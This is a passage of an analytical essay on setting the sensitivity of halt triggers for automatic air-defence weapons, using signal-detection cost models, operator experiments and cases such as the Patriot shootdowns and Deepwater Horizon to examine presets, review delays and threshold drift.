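The closest military experiments tested an aid that helps infantry identify friendly soldiers. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a series of Canadian experiments on this aid, including work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. The researchers compared how readily people fired with how readily they should have fired, given the aid's reliability and the payoffs. People had trouble estimating the aid's reliability themselves, but relied on it appropriately once the researchers told them how reliable it was.

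This suggests telling crews what share of halts is true. But a crew told that one halt in six is true may take this as permission to dismiss halts, so crews also need to know that, with a cost ratio of 20, a one-in-six chance of an anomaly is more than three times the minimum that justifies stopping.

The operator's standard for approving a shot can also change. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When their instructions described a general threat, they reported more hostile people and mistook friends or neutrals for enemies slightly more often. An air raid might likewise make an operator more willing to approve a halted shot, even if nobody has changed the trigger.

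Newer military research has not yet filled the gap. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events involving armed drones, four-legged robots and other systems. The analysis was still under way, and an early version of their questionnaire did not measure trust clearly. One live exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Trust also only roughly predicts how soldiers will respond to a halt. A more direct experiment would give trained crews a mixture of true and false halts during a simulated raid and count how many true ones they approved.

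### Air traffic controllers and unanswered alerts

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 alerts that warned American controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Controllers handling aircraft en route did not respond to 62% of them, and those handling aircraft near airports did not respond to 44%. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, so these rates don't by themselves show a severe cry-wolf effect.

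An unanswered alert often meant that the controller already knew about the aircraft. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of the alerts were unnecessary.

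The data can't show that false alerts are harmless, though, because no unanswered alert in the sample ended in an error. They provide little evidence about how controllers respond to the rare alert they need. The Federal Aviation Administration had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitize controllers.

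The reassuring part also applies less well to automatic weapons. Controllers direct the aircraft themselves, so they usually know the traffic situation before an alert appears. The operator of a battery in automatic mode may not have looked at a particular track until the trigger halts the engagement. That operator has less information to work with if the halt is true, and less reason to be confident when dismissing a halt.

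### When a more sensitive trigger stops fewer bad shots

In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 1.45 to 0.5 raises the number of true halts in 10,000 engagements from 142 to 187 and the number of false halts from 723 to 3,024. Suppose the crew checked every halt properly at the old threshold. If they override more than 24% of true halts at the new one, the system stops fewer bad shots than it did at the old threshold.

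The next table assumes that crews override more halts without checking them as the share of true halts falls. The override rates are invented. As before, a false halt is weighted 1 and a bad shot 20.

| Threshold | False halts | True halts | Share of true halts | True halts waved through (assumed) | Bad shots stopped | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 223 | 100 | 1 in 3 | 5% | 95 | 2,323 |
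| 1.45 | 723 | 142 | 1 in 6 | 20% | 114 | 2,451 |
| 1.0 | 1,555 | 168 | 1 in 10 | 40% | 101 | 3,536 |
| 0.5 | 3,024 | 187 | 1 in 17 | 60% | 75 | 5,531 |

For the trigger alone, 1.45 was the best threshold. For the pair, a threshold of 2.0 gives a lower total loss because the crew faces 500 fewer false halts, even though it stops fewer bad shots. At 0.5, the total loss is higher than the 4,000 that would result from having no trigger.

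Waving halts through has the benefit of shortening the false ones. If a false halt causes no loss when the crew waves it through, and the crew waves through true and false halts at the same rate, the thresholds of 1.45 and 2.0 lead to almost the same loss, though the lower thresholds are still worse.

No experiment has shown that crews would behave this way. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid prone to false alarms reduced acceptance of true alarms to 93%, a drop far too small to cancel the gain from a lower threshold. But the students in that experiment had nothing to fear from checking, and more than half of their alarms were true. A lower threshold could still backfire, so designers should test for this with crews and compare the results with the break-even figure of 24%.

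A better detector can stop more bad shots without making a larger share of halts false. With d′ = 3 and a threshold of 1.80, about one halt in three is true, the same as with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 2.0. If crews again override 5% of halts, the better detector stops 168 bad shots instead of 95.

The best threshold may also differ between operators. Gadala and colleagues tested 47 people with a simulated spell-checker at two thresholds. The more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30% for the more able users on easier passages, but the better setting depended on the user and the difficulty of the text. Spell-checking is very different from air defence, but the result is a reason to test a halt trigger with novices and experts, in quiet and busy conditions, before giving every unit the same setting.

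### Graded halts and reasons

Designers can give the operator more information without changing the threshold. A graded alert shows how strong the evidence is, not only whether it crossed the threshold. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts that become more obvious as a situation becomes more urgent.

In the example with a threshold of 1.45, a graded halt could be red for scores above 2.95 and amber for scores between 1.45 and 2.95. In 10,000 engagements, there would be about 50 red halts, of which two in three would be true, and 815 amber halts, of which only about one in eight would be true. Operators would have good reason to take red halts seriously. But 108 of the 142 true halts would be amber, so a crew that learned to dismiss amber halts would lose most of the trigger's benefit.

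Experiments on graded alerts have given mixed results. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) had people search for abnormal shapes using aids that all had a d′ of 2. Every aid improved detection, and the graded ones tended to help slightly more than a plain yes-or-no aid. In earlier work that Swanson reviews, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found that grading improved decisions only when the aid was prone to false alarms, which is encouraging for halt triggers. Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no benefit from grading.

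A halt can also come with a reason. An operator learns much more from "Data link down for two hours" than from an anomaly score of 1.9, including which information is suspect and what to check instead. On USS Gettysburg, where the new watch did not know about the IFF fault, such a message might have been useful even before the first track appeared. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) provides some support from other automated aids. It reports that making an aid more transparent helped people use its advice accurately, while feedback meant to calibrate their trust had no benefit.

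Where the reason appears on the screen may matter too. In one of the Canadian experiments, people relied on the rifle aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its identification of the target. In Meyer's earlier experiment, however, people had particular difficulty ignoring an uninformative warning when it was part of the display they were judging. Placing the reason next to the track is probably right for a failed link, which is a fact, but riskier for a noisy score.

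### Minimum review times

A designer could also stop operators from approving a shot too quickly. In 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. The proposal covers far more than halted engagements, but the equivalent for a halt trigger would be to lock the approval button for five seconds after each halt.

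ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number on two kinds of research. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. ARI treats roughly ten seconds as an upper bound because research on combat identification found that delays of that length in updating positions made identification significantly worse. But that finding concerns old data, and an operator who spends ten seconds looking at a live track does not have the same problem, so the research gives little reason to keep reviews short.

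ARI also cites the Tornado shootdown and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the inquiry is right, the crew had around twelve times the proposed minimum and still made the wrong decision. In its full report, ARI accepts that time is not enough and that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

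A five-second lock does more harm when there is less slack. If operators take 30 seconds on average, as in the earlier illustration, only about 15% of answers would arrive in under five seconds without the lock. Delaying those answers makes almost no difference for a missile battery that can wait 90 seconds. For the last-ditch gun with five seconds of slack, the lock raises the chance of a late answer from 85% to 100%.

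In a raid, though, one operator would need at least 100 seconds to clear 20 halted tracks at five seconds each, which is longer than the battery can wait. Starting the five-second wait on every halted track at once would avoid the queue, but the operator could then approve all 20 after five seconds without looking at any of them.

To meet the objection that a delay would hamper defences that must act fast, ARI's proposal excludes systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles against rockets, and guns that shoot down artillery shells. Commanders could also waive the minimum delay for operational need, but would have to notify Congress. Another objection is that China or Russia might field weapons without any such delay. ARI concedes that too long a delay would be a disadvantage, but argues that five seconds would do little harm where the exclusions do not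 apply.

The exclusion for incoming munitions would be weak if it depended on what the weapon or its crew believed the target to be. The Tornado and the Gettysburg's F/A-18 were both friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles, so they would have lost the protection of the delay because of the mistake it was meant to catch. It would be safer to exclude whole types of weapon that are used where friendly aircraft don't fly. A battery that defends against both missiles and aircraft could keep the delay whenever its trigger has halted, provided it has enough slack.

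A long review doesn't help if operators don't realize they are authorizing a shot. After the Tornado shootdown, according to ARI, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In the second Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft in that war, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but this automatically started an engagement. The director either had not known that it would or had forgotten under pressure. A halted weapon needs a re-authorization command that crews use for nothing else.

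## Whether commanders should change sensitivity with the threat level

A crew that expects a raid has good reason to want fewer halts. A false halt of half a minute may only waste time on a quiet night, but it can let a drone through when twenty arrive together. An attack can also bring jamming, decoys and confusion, which make the weapon's information wrong more often. The danger of false halts is a reason to raise the threshold for halting, while the less reliable information is a reason to lower it, so a commander can't tell from the threat level alone which way to move it.

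### Why a raid can call for fewer halts

In the earlier illustration of a missile battery, re-authorization had a 5% chance of coming too late after a single halt, but an 85% chance, 17 times as high, when 20 tracks halted together. Other defences are also busier during a raid and less likely to stop whatever the battery lets through. A false halt during a raid could therefore plausibly do ten times as much harm as usual.

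In the worked example (d′ = 2, a base rate of 2%, C_FH = 1 and C_MA = 20), the best threshold was 1.45, at which the trigger catches 71% of anomalies and halts 7.4% of normal engagements. If C_FH rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the critical likelihood ratio rises from 2.45 to 24.5, and the best threshold becomes 2.60. At that threshold, the trigger catches only 27% of anomalies and halts 0.5% of normal engagements.

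In this case, leaving the threshold at 1.45 would result in an expected loss of 0.84 per engagement, compared with 0.34 at the new threshold and 0.40 with no trigger. A crew that could not change the setting would therefore do better to switch the trigger off.

The commander is also the person most likely to know that the consequences of a needless or missed halt have changed. A designer has to choose a threshold for an average night, perhaps years in advance, but the commander knows how many drones are coming, whether another battery covers the same sector, and whether a second operator can review halts.

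### Why it can also call for more

The calculation above assumed that the base rate stayed at 2% during the raid. If jamming and decoys raise it to 10%, the best threshold is 1.75 and the trigger catches 60% of anomalies. If the base rate reaches about 17%, the best threshold is 1.45 again, because the odds of an anomaly have risen tenfold, which cancels the tenfold rise in the harm from a false halt.

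The table gives the expected cost per engagement for several settings. C_FH is 1 on the quiet night and 10 in the raids.

| Threshold | Quiet night, base rate 2% | Raid, base rate 2% | Raid, base rate 10% | Raid, base rate 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.45 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| 2.60 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1.49 | 2.51 |
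| Never halt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 3.40 |

A commander who considers only the harm from false halts will move the threshold to 2.60. If the base rate has in fact risen to 10%, this is worse than leaving the threshold alone (1.49 against 1.25). The two thresholds do equally well at a base rate of about 7%.

There seem to be no public figures on how much an attack raises the base rate. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) lists enemy jamming, lost communications and battle damage among the typical safety concerns for military unmanned systems, but gives no rates for them. The Gettysburg shootdown only partly supports the idea that attacks raise the base rate, because the cruiser's data link had been degrading for weeks and the Houthi attack that night didn't cause the fault. A raid by cheap drones with no jamming might hardly change the base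 rate.

The cost of a missed anomaly, C_MA, can change too. When nearly every track is hostile, a weapon with an unreliable picture will usually hit an enemy anyway, so C_MA falls. If C_MA halves to 10 in the raid with a 10% base rate, the best threshold rises from 1.75 to 2.10. Friendly jets returning through the same air would push C_MA back up. Jamming could also make the detector worse at distinguishing anomalies. If d′ falls to 1.5 and C_MA is 20, the best threshold stays at about 1.75, but the trigger catches 40% of anomalies instead of 60%, and changing the threshold can't recover the difference.

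Changing some of these quantities is easier than recalculating the threshold. Adding a second operator shortens the queue of halted tracks, which lowers C_FH. Keeping returning jets out of the battery's range lowers C_MA. Both measures leave the trigger at a setting that engineers have tested.

### How far people move a threshold

Even a commander who knew the new base rate and how harmful each kind of error had become would still have to turn that knowledge into a setting, which people do poorly. In the first experiment by Botzer and colleagues, 72 students decided whether to produce or discard each product using only a red or green cue. They chose the cue's threshold and could change it after every ten products. Either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. Students lost 50 points for one kind of error and 120 for the other, and the researchers swapped these penalties between batches.

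Swapping the costs moved the best setting by about 1.7 units of log likelihood ratio. The students moved their settings in the right direction, but by less than 0.5 units on average. They didn't get better at weighting the costs with practice. Botzer and colleagues describe this kind of underreaction, known as "sluggish beta", as a robust finding in signal detection experiments.

A tenfold rise in the loss from a false halt calls for a move of 2.3 units. A commander who, like the students, moved only about a quarter of the way would raise the threshold from 1.45 to roughly 1.75. That happens to be the best setting if the base rate has also risen to 10%. If the base rate hasn't changed, the expected loss is 0.55 instead of 0.34. Underreacting is therefore fairly harmless when the two effects of an attack offset each other, but the commander couldn't know whether they did.

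Students adjusted to base rates much better when the screen showed predictive values, meaning how often a red or green cue would be right at each setting. When the share of faulty products changed, these students moved their thresholds by about 3.6 units, almost exactly the 3.5 that the theory requires. Students who instead saw diagnostic values, meaning how often the system would flag a faulty product and how often it would pass a good one, moved theirs by only about 1.2 units. But when the costs changed, the group with predictive values moved their thresholds by only about 0.2 units, and the group with diagnostic values by about 0.8.

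In the second experiment, with 57 students, the researchers made the comparison more direct by choosing two changes that each called for lowering the threshold by the same amount. At the start, 30% of products were faulty and a false alarm cost 2.4 times as much as a miss. The researchers then either raised the share of faulty products to 85% or changed the costs so that a miss cost more than five times as much as a false alarm.

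| | Move after the fault rate changed | Move after the costs changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best setting | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Students shown predictive values | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Students shown diagnostic values | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The display suggested earlier, which would show what share of halts would be true at each setting, might help a commander respond to jamming. But it is unlikely to help the commander account for the greater harm a false halt does during a raid, which is the main reason to make the trigger less sensitive then.

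The students' own accounts help explain the result. Many said they looked for a setting that made one of the displayed probabilities about 95% and the other about 85%. Such a rule takes little account of how serious each kind of error is, and it would work very badly for a halt trigger. At a base rate of 2%, a commander who insisted that 80% of halts be true would need a threshold of about 3.3, and the trigger would catch only 10% of anomalies. Botzer and colleagues foresaw this problem, so they limited their advice about predictive values to cases where faults are not very rare. They mainly advised calculating thresholds from a model and setting them automatically whenever possible.

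In an earlier experiment with more mixed results, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) compared warning thresholds that people adjusted with thresholds that a computer set at the best value. According to Botzer and colleagues, people adjusted in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as those with the computer's settings. One possible reason is that moderate errors in a threshold often do little harm, as in the worked example. In a raid, however, staying at 1.45 can do two and a half times as much harm as the best setting.

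Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two obstacles to adjusting a threshold well. The first is that the correct setting is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alarms. A crew sees every false halt but may never hear of most missed anomalies, so anyone adjusting the trigger from experience would tend to make it less sensitive.

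The second obstacle is that the information needed for the choice is hard to collect. Even if a battery's crew knew the truth about each of its 20 engagements during a raid, the number of anomalies couldn't reliably show whether the base rate was still 2% or had risen to 10%. There is a 33% chance of at least one anomaly at the 2% rate, and a 12% chance of none at the 10% rate. A commander would do better to look for causes, such as a dead link or reports of jamming from other units, than to count anomalies.

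### From students to commanders

None of the participants were soldiers, but in most respects Botzer's students had an easier task than a commander would. They knew the exact fault rate and costs, and after every decision they learned whether they had been right. They typically spent 10 to 17 seconds choosing a setting, and they were not under fire. If people misjudge the effect of costs under those conditions, better information is unlikely to keep commanders from doing the same.

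A commander has advantages that the experiments left out, including training, a staff and knowledge of why the information might be wrong. Fear could also change the result. A student lost points from the same total for either error, while a crew under attack may die because of a false halt and may never meet the pilot endangered by a missed anomaly. Such a crew could easily overreact to the consequences of a false halt, whereas the students underreacted.

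The size of the students' error therefore shouldn't carry over to commanders, and its direction may not either. But commanders, like the students, will probably find it hard to turn a change in costs into the right change in a threshold. An experiment with air defence crews would provide much better evidence. Researchers could vary the size of a simulated raid and the amount of jamming separately, and record where the crews set the trigger.

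### Military precedents

Air defence commanders already change how freely their crews may fire. Army Study Guide, a training website for American soldiers, lists three settings, called weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", crews fire at any aircraft they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

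The same material has a separate scale for the threat. A red warning means that an attack is imminent or under way, yellow that one is probable, and white that one is improbable. A commander can therefore declare a red warning and still keep weapons tight while friendly aircraft are returning. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander can delegate authority over both scales down to the tactical level, and sets limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. This is a good model for a halt trigger because it treats the threat and the freedom to fire as separate decisions.

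Weapons control status changes how certain a crew must be before firing, whereas sensitivity concerns whether the evidence behind an identification is still reliable. Under weapons tight, a friendly jet whose IFF has failed would not be considered hostile because of its silence alone, but under weapons free it may look like a permitted target because nobody has positively identified it as friendly. A commander who changes from tight to free during a raid therefore has a reason to make the trigger more sensitive to IFF faults, even though the raid is also a reason to want fewer halts. Weapons tight does not guarantee a friendly jet's safety, however, since the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a hostile missile.

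The automatic modes on Patriot and Aegis are a second precedent. Crews choose between a few modes that engineers have built and tested, which is much easier than choosing a number. But changing modes can also be dangerous, as the unintended Patriot engagement in 2003 showed.

The Department of Defense's guide on unmanned systems calls for designs that change modes safely and verifiably and prevent hazardous combinations of modes. It also notes that a state that is safe in one mode may not be safe in another. For example, an armed weapon is acceptable during an attack but unsafe in transport. Similarly, a threshold of 2.60 could be acceptable in a raid with working sensors but unsafe an hour later.

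The third precedent is the battle short, a switch that bypasses the safety interlocks on essential equipment during combat. The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) defines an interlock as an automatic switch that cuts all power when someone removes an access door, cover or plate. Cutting the power protects technicians from electric shock, but in battle it could shut down equipment that the crew needs to survive.

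A battle short for a halt trigger would mean never halting. In the raid with a 2% base rate, the loss would be only slightly higher than with the best setting (0.40 against 0.34), so a bypass would be defensible. At a base rate of 10%, the gap is much larger (2.00 against 1.16). The comparison with electrical equipment also fails because bypassing an interlock on a radar cabinet mostly endangers the ship's own crew, who benefit from keeping the radar running, while bypassing a halt trigger mostly endangers pilots and civilians, who may get nothing in return.

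Although contractors don't have to follow the handbook, two parts of its advice would still be worth copying. Equipment with a battle short should give a visible and an audible warning, and the switch should not bypass interlocks for catastrophic faults. With a combat setting, a halt trigger could likewise ignore moderately high anomaly scores but still halt the weapon when the IFF has failed and friendly aircraft are in the sector.

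*Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations*, a U.S. Navy report (Brown, 1989), is stricter. Brown recommends that a system not let anyone circumvent an unsafe condition it has detected. He also recommends that operators be unable to change safety-critical timing values from their consoles unless the system's function requires it. That exception could cover a halt trigger if its buyers decide that adjusting to a raid is part of its function. Brown warns against using his recommendations as a checklist and says designers must tailor them to each system.

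### Five ways to control the setting

Free adjustment, in which the commander can choose any threshold at any time, is most useful in situations that no designer foresaw. It may also make people take the trigger more seriously. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) compared an adjustable warning system with a fixed, low-threshold one in a simulated computer security task. People with the adjustable system trusted it more, reported a lower workload, complied with more alarms and performed better. They also preferred high thresholds, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer false alarms, and a fixed system with a higher threshold might have done as well.

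The main problem with letting commanders adjust sensitivity freely is that the setting depends on who is in command. In the same experiment, people with a greater appetite for financial risk chose higher thresholds. Two commanders facing the same raid could therefore expose returning pilots to quite different dangers. Users also may not be able to tell which setting serves them best. In the spell-checking experiment by Gadala and colleagues, people were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that led them to make fewer errors. Wiczorek and Zirk themselves recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-related tasks such as computer security, a category that does not include missile batteries.

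Automatic adjustment is faster than human choice and avoids differences between commanders. A computer can count tracks, check the link and the IFF, estimate the time left for re-authorization and recalculate the threshold within a fraction of a second. Automatic adjustment works best when those measurements are accurate and engineers know how each one affects the consequences of errors and the base rate.

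The main problem with letting a computer adjust sensitivity is that its measurements may come from the same sensor data the trigger is supposed to check. Suppose an enemy feeds the radar 30 false drones. The computer registers a large raid, calculates that false halts have become more harmful, and makes the trigger less sensitive just when the data are wrong. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the computer raise sensitivity on its own but requiring confirmation from an independent source, such as another unit's radar, before it lowers sensitivity. An enemy could still provoke halts by causing the computer to raise sensitivity, so this rule suits weapons that can safely wait.

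With a fixed threshold, nobody can choose a bad setting during a raid, and every test result applies to the setting the crew uses. In the four situations in the cost table, a fixed threshold of 2.0 has a cost at most about 26% above that of the best setting. If a commander chooses 2.60 when the base rate is 17%, the cost is 57% above that of the best setting. Unless commanders can tell these situations apart, adjusting the threshold could easily do more harm than good.

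The designer would have to choose that threshold with raids in mind, though, because the best setting for a quiet night does badly in a raid. A fixed threshold also fails when the penalties for errors change by more than the designer expected. If a false halt in a raid carries a penalty of 40 and the base rate is still 2%, a threshold of 2.0 gives an expected loss of 1.09 per engagement, compared with 0.40 for never halting. A crew in that position would have a strong reason to look for a way around the trigger.

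A bounded range is a compromise that lets the commander adjust the threshold between limits engineers have tested. With d′ = 2, an upper limit of 2.0 means that the trigger will catch at least half of all anomalies, whatever setting the commander chooses. A bounded range works best when local knowledge is valuable but the designer can identify indefensible settings. It also limits the damage when someone adjusts the threshold in the wrong direction.

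Narrow limits on the threshold cause the same trouble as a fixed threshold when a false halt becomes extremely harmful. If the limits are wide, the commander still has to pick a number, and a crew may set the threshold to the upper limit whenever an attack begins. The guarantee of catching half of all anomalies also no longer holds if jamming lowers detector quality. At d′ = 1.5, a threshold of 2.0 catches only 31% of them.

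With tested presets, the commander reports facts instead of entering a number. In the simplest version, the commander reports whether there is a raid and whether the link, IFF and radar are working normally. The table shows the best thresholds if a raid makes a false halt ten times as harmful and faults or jamming raise the base rate from 2% to 10%.

| | Equipment working normally | Faults or jamming |
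| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet night | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Raid | 2.60 | 1.75 |

A preset labelled only "high threat" would have to use one threshold for both situations in the bottom row. Asking about the equipment separately avoids that, and a crew can often answer these questions. More presets could account for returning aircraft, although a long list would again make it difficult to choose.

Presets are probably the best choice for most weapons that meet both quiet nights and raids, because they spare people the step they do worst, converting the harm from each kind of error into a threshold. They work best in a raid that resembles one of the tested situations. They fail mainly when the crew answers one of the questions wrongly. The crew of Gettysburg believed that its link and IFF were working, so with these presets it would have selected 2.60 in a raid when the correct setting was 1.75. The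 trigger should therefore check the equipment itself where it can, and block the least sensitive preset if the check fails.

The right presets may also differ between crews. One could argue that novices need more halts because they miss signs of trouble, or fewer because they respond badly to false ones. Gadala and colleagues describe the same dilemma for novice drivers and collision alerts, and suggest that an organization such as a trucking company could use test results to write rules for its own drivers. A military unit could similarly choose among tested presets for its crews rather than invent new ones. The Department of Defense's guide on unmanned systems gives another reason not to invent presets in the field, warning that software changes there can introduce failures if the new software doesn't match the hardware or loads incompletely.

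The controls could follow the recommendation in Brown's report that starting anything hazardous should take at least two separate actions, and returning to a safe state only one. On a weapon that does not need to fire immediately, lowering the halt trigger's sensitivity could take two deliberate steps and raising it only one. This would work less well for a gun that is the last defence against a missile, because an accidental return to high sensitivity could stop it from firing.

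Somebody also has to change the setting back after the raid. Leaving the threshold at 2.60 on a quiet night raises the loss per engagement from 0.19 to 0.29, and the crew may not notice, because the only visible effect is that the trigger rarely halts. Repeatedly leaving temporary settings in place is a form of threshold drift. When testers disable interlocks, Brown recommends displaying the interlocks' status throughout and having software check that they are working again before normal operation resumes. A raid preset could follow the same rule and also expire after a set time unless the commander renews it. It should expire only when no engagement is in progress, so that the trigger doesn't become more sensitive while a missile is incoming.

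## How sensitivity settings drift under operational pressure

A forgotten raid preset is one of several steps that can add up to threshold drift. A crew might also raise the threshold after a bad week, mute the trigger for a night, or get used to approving halts, and each step can seem reasonable at the time. Most of these steps make halts less likely, because crews learn far more about unnecessary halts than about missed ones.

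The crew sees a false halt, but a missed anomaly often goes unnoticed because the battery may still destroy a drone. Even a correct halt can look like a mistake. If the trigger stops the weapon because of a dead link and the track turns out to be a drone, the crew remembers the lost time rather than the dead link.

People adjust to the errors they hear about. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, researchers misled people about their mistakes on a memory test. Those who heard that they kept mistaking new things for familiar ones became stricter about calling things familiar (0.40 on a scale where the control group scored 0.16). Those who heard that they kept overlooking things became less strict (−0.15). A crew gets similarly one-sided feedback, even though no one is deceiving it.

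Research on searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, supports the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, and feedback after every trial made this shift larger. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The formula for the best threshold also calls for more evidence when targets are rare, so the shift isn't wrong in itself. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the average may be inflated.

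### A model of one-sided learning

Take the trigger from the worked example, with d′ = 2 and a base rate of 2%. Suppose the crew raises the threshold by one small step after each false halt. After each missed anomaly it discovers, it lowers the threshold by 20 steps, because it considers a miss 20 times as bad. The threshold settles where the upward and downward steps balance on average:

0.98 × [1 − Φ(c)] = 20 × q × 0.02 × Φ(c − 2).

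Here c is the threshold, q is the share of missed anomalies that the crew discovers, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The left side is the rate of false halts, and the right side is 20 times the rate of discovered misses. Psychologists use the same kind of balance on purpose. Kaernbach's *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method* (1991) proposed weakening a signal by one step after each right answer and strengthening it by three steps after each wrong one, to find the level at which people answer correctly 75% of the time.

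| Missed anomalies discovered | Threshold settles at | False halts per 10,000 engagements | Missed anomalies per 10,000 | Anomalies caught | Expected cost per engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.29 | 960 | 48 | 76% | 0.19 |
| Half | 1.52 | 631 | 63 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.03 | 205 | 103 | 49% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.73 | 31 | 154 | 23% | 0.31 |

If the crew discovers no misses at all, the threshold never stops rising, though it rises more and more slowly.

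The crew would have trouble noticing any of this. In every row it sees 20 false halts for each miss it knows about, which is the balance it was aiming for. The total cost doesn't rise much either, at least down to the third row, but more of it falls on people outside the crew. Between the first row and the third, the crew's false halts fall by almost four fifths, while missed anomalies, which mostly endanger other people, more than double.

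The crew's rule wouldn't lead to the best threshold, which is 1.45, even if the crew discovered all its misses. The rule makes the total harm from each type of error equal, whereas the best threshold minimises the sum of the two totals. With these numbers, the rule would lead to 1.45 if the crew discovered about 62% of its misses.

The threshold can also drift a long way before the crew discovers a missed anomaly. Suppose it starts at 1.45, each step is 0.01 and the crew discovers one in ten missed anomalies. On average, the threshold takes about 800 engagements to get halfway to 2.03. In that time the crew deals with about 40 false halts and discovers, on average, less than one missed anomaly.

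The model assumes that d′ and the base rate stay constant, that the trigger checks each engagement once, that engagements are independent, and that every miss is equally likely to be discovered. It also assumes that the crew can tell false halts from correct ones. If the crew mistook every correct halt for a false one, the threshold in the third row would settle at 2.18 instead, and the trigger would catch 43% of anomalies.

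The assumption about discovery is the least realistic. Far more people find out about a miss that destroys a friendly jet than about one that destroys a drone. A real threshold might therefore creep upwards for years and then drop sharply after a disaster. No one seems to have fitted a model like this to records from a real weapon, so its percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

### Drift that leaves the setting alone

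In the model, the crew changes the displayed setting, so the change is visible. The working threshold can also move while the displayed setting stays the same, and that drift is harder to detect.

Sensitivity can drift when crews mute alarms, and the oil rig Deepwater Horizon is a well-documented example. In April 2010 gas from the well exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) reported testimony that it was standard practice to "inhibit" some gas detectors. An inhibited detector still showed gas on the control panel but did not sound the alarm, so that false alarms would not wake the crew. According to Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, which carries part of a Los Angeles Times article, the technician who testified had found the alarm inhibited about a year earlier.

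The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown, which is closer to a halt trigger. Air pressure kept gas out of the drill-floor cabin that housed the control panel for the well's blowout preventer. If the pressure dropped, the system cut the power so that nothing could ignite the gas. But the pressure also dropped when somebody left a door open, and the crew got tired of losing power for no reason. The chief electrician had heard that the system had "been in bypass for five years".

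The shipping news site gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) disputed parts of this. It pointed out that the bridge could still see the inhibited detectors' readings, and quoted a former engineer of the rig's owner, Transocean, who denied that the whole fleet ran with the shutdown bypassed. Transocean employees helped with the article, so it isn't neutral, but its first point agrees with the U.S. Coast Guard report. Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, but nobody shut down the engines, and the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. The case is therefore good evidence that people mute safety systems because of false alarms, but much weaker evidence that the muting caused any deaths.

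An audit seven months before the explosion found that the fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin was showing several faults and an override, which together made the system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know. This finding may be more relevant to halt triggers, because a crew that takes over a muted trigger from the previous watch could be just as unaware of it.

Routine re-authorization is harder to spot, because the trigger keeps halting the weapon and the display still shows 1.45. If operators re-authorize the weapon without looking after every halt with a score under 2.95, as a crew might with amber halts, the effective threshold is 2.95. Unlike with muting, the crew hears every alert, but the effect on a returning jet is much the same.

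A software update can change the effective threshold without anyone on the battery touching the setting. If new filtering lowers every anomaly score by 0.5, a setting of 1.45 works like 1.95 did before, and the trigger catches 52% of anomalies instead of 71%. The engineers may have been trying to improve the radar picture without considering the trigger.

Changing conditions can also cause drift. If dust raises every score by 0.5, the trigger at 1.45 halts 17% of normal engagements instead of 7.4%. The crew complains, and somebody sensibly raises the threshold to 1.95. When the dust clears, the trigger catches only 52% of anomalies, but nobody complains because there are very few false halts. People notice when there are too many halts but not when there are too few, so conditions that change back and forth can move the threshold steadily upwards.

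### Why organizations let it happen

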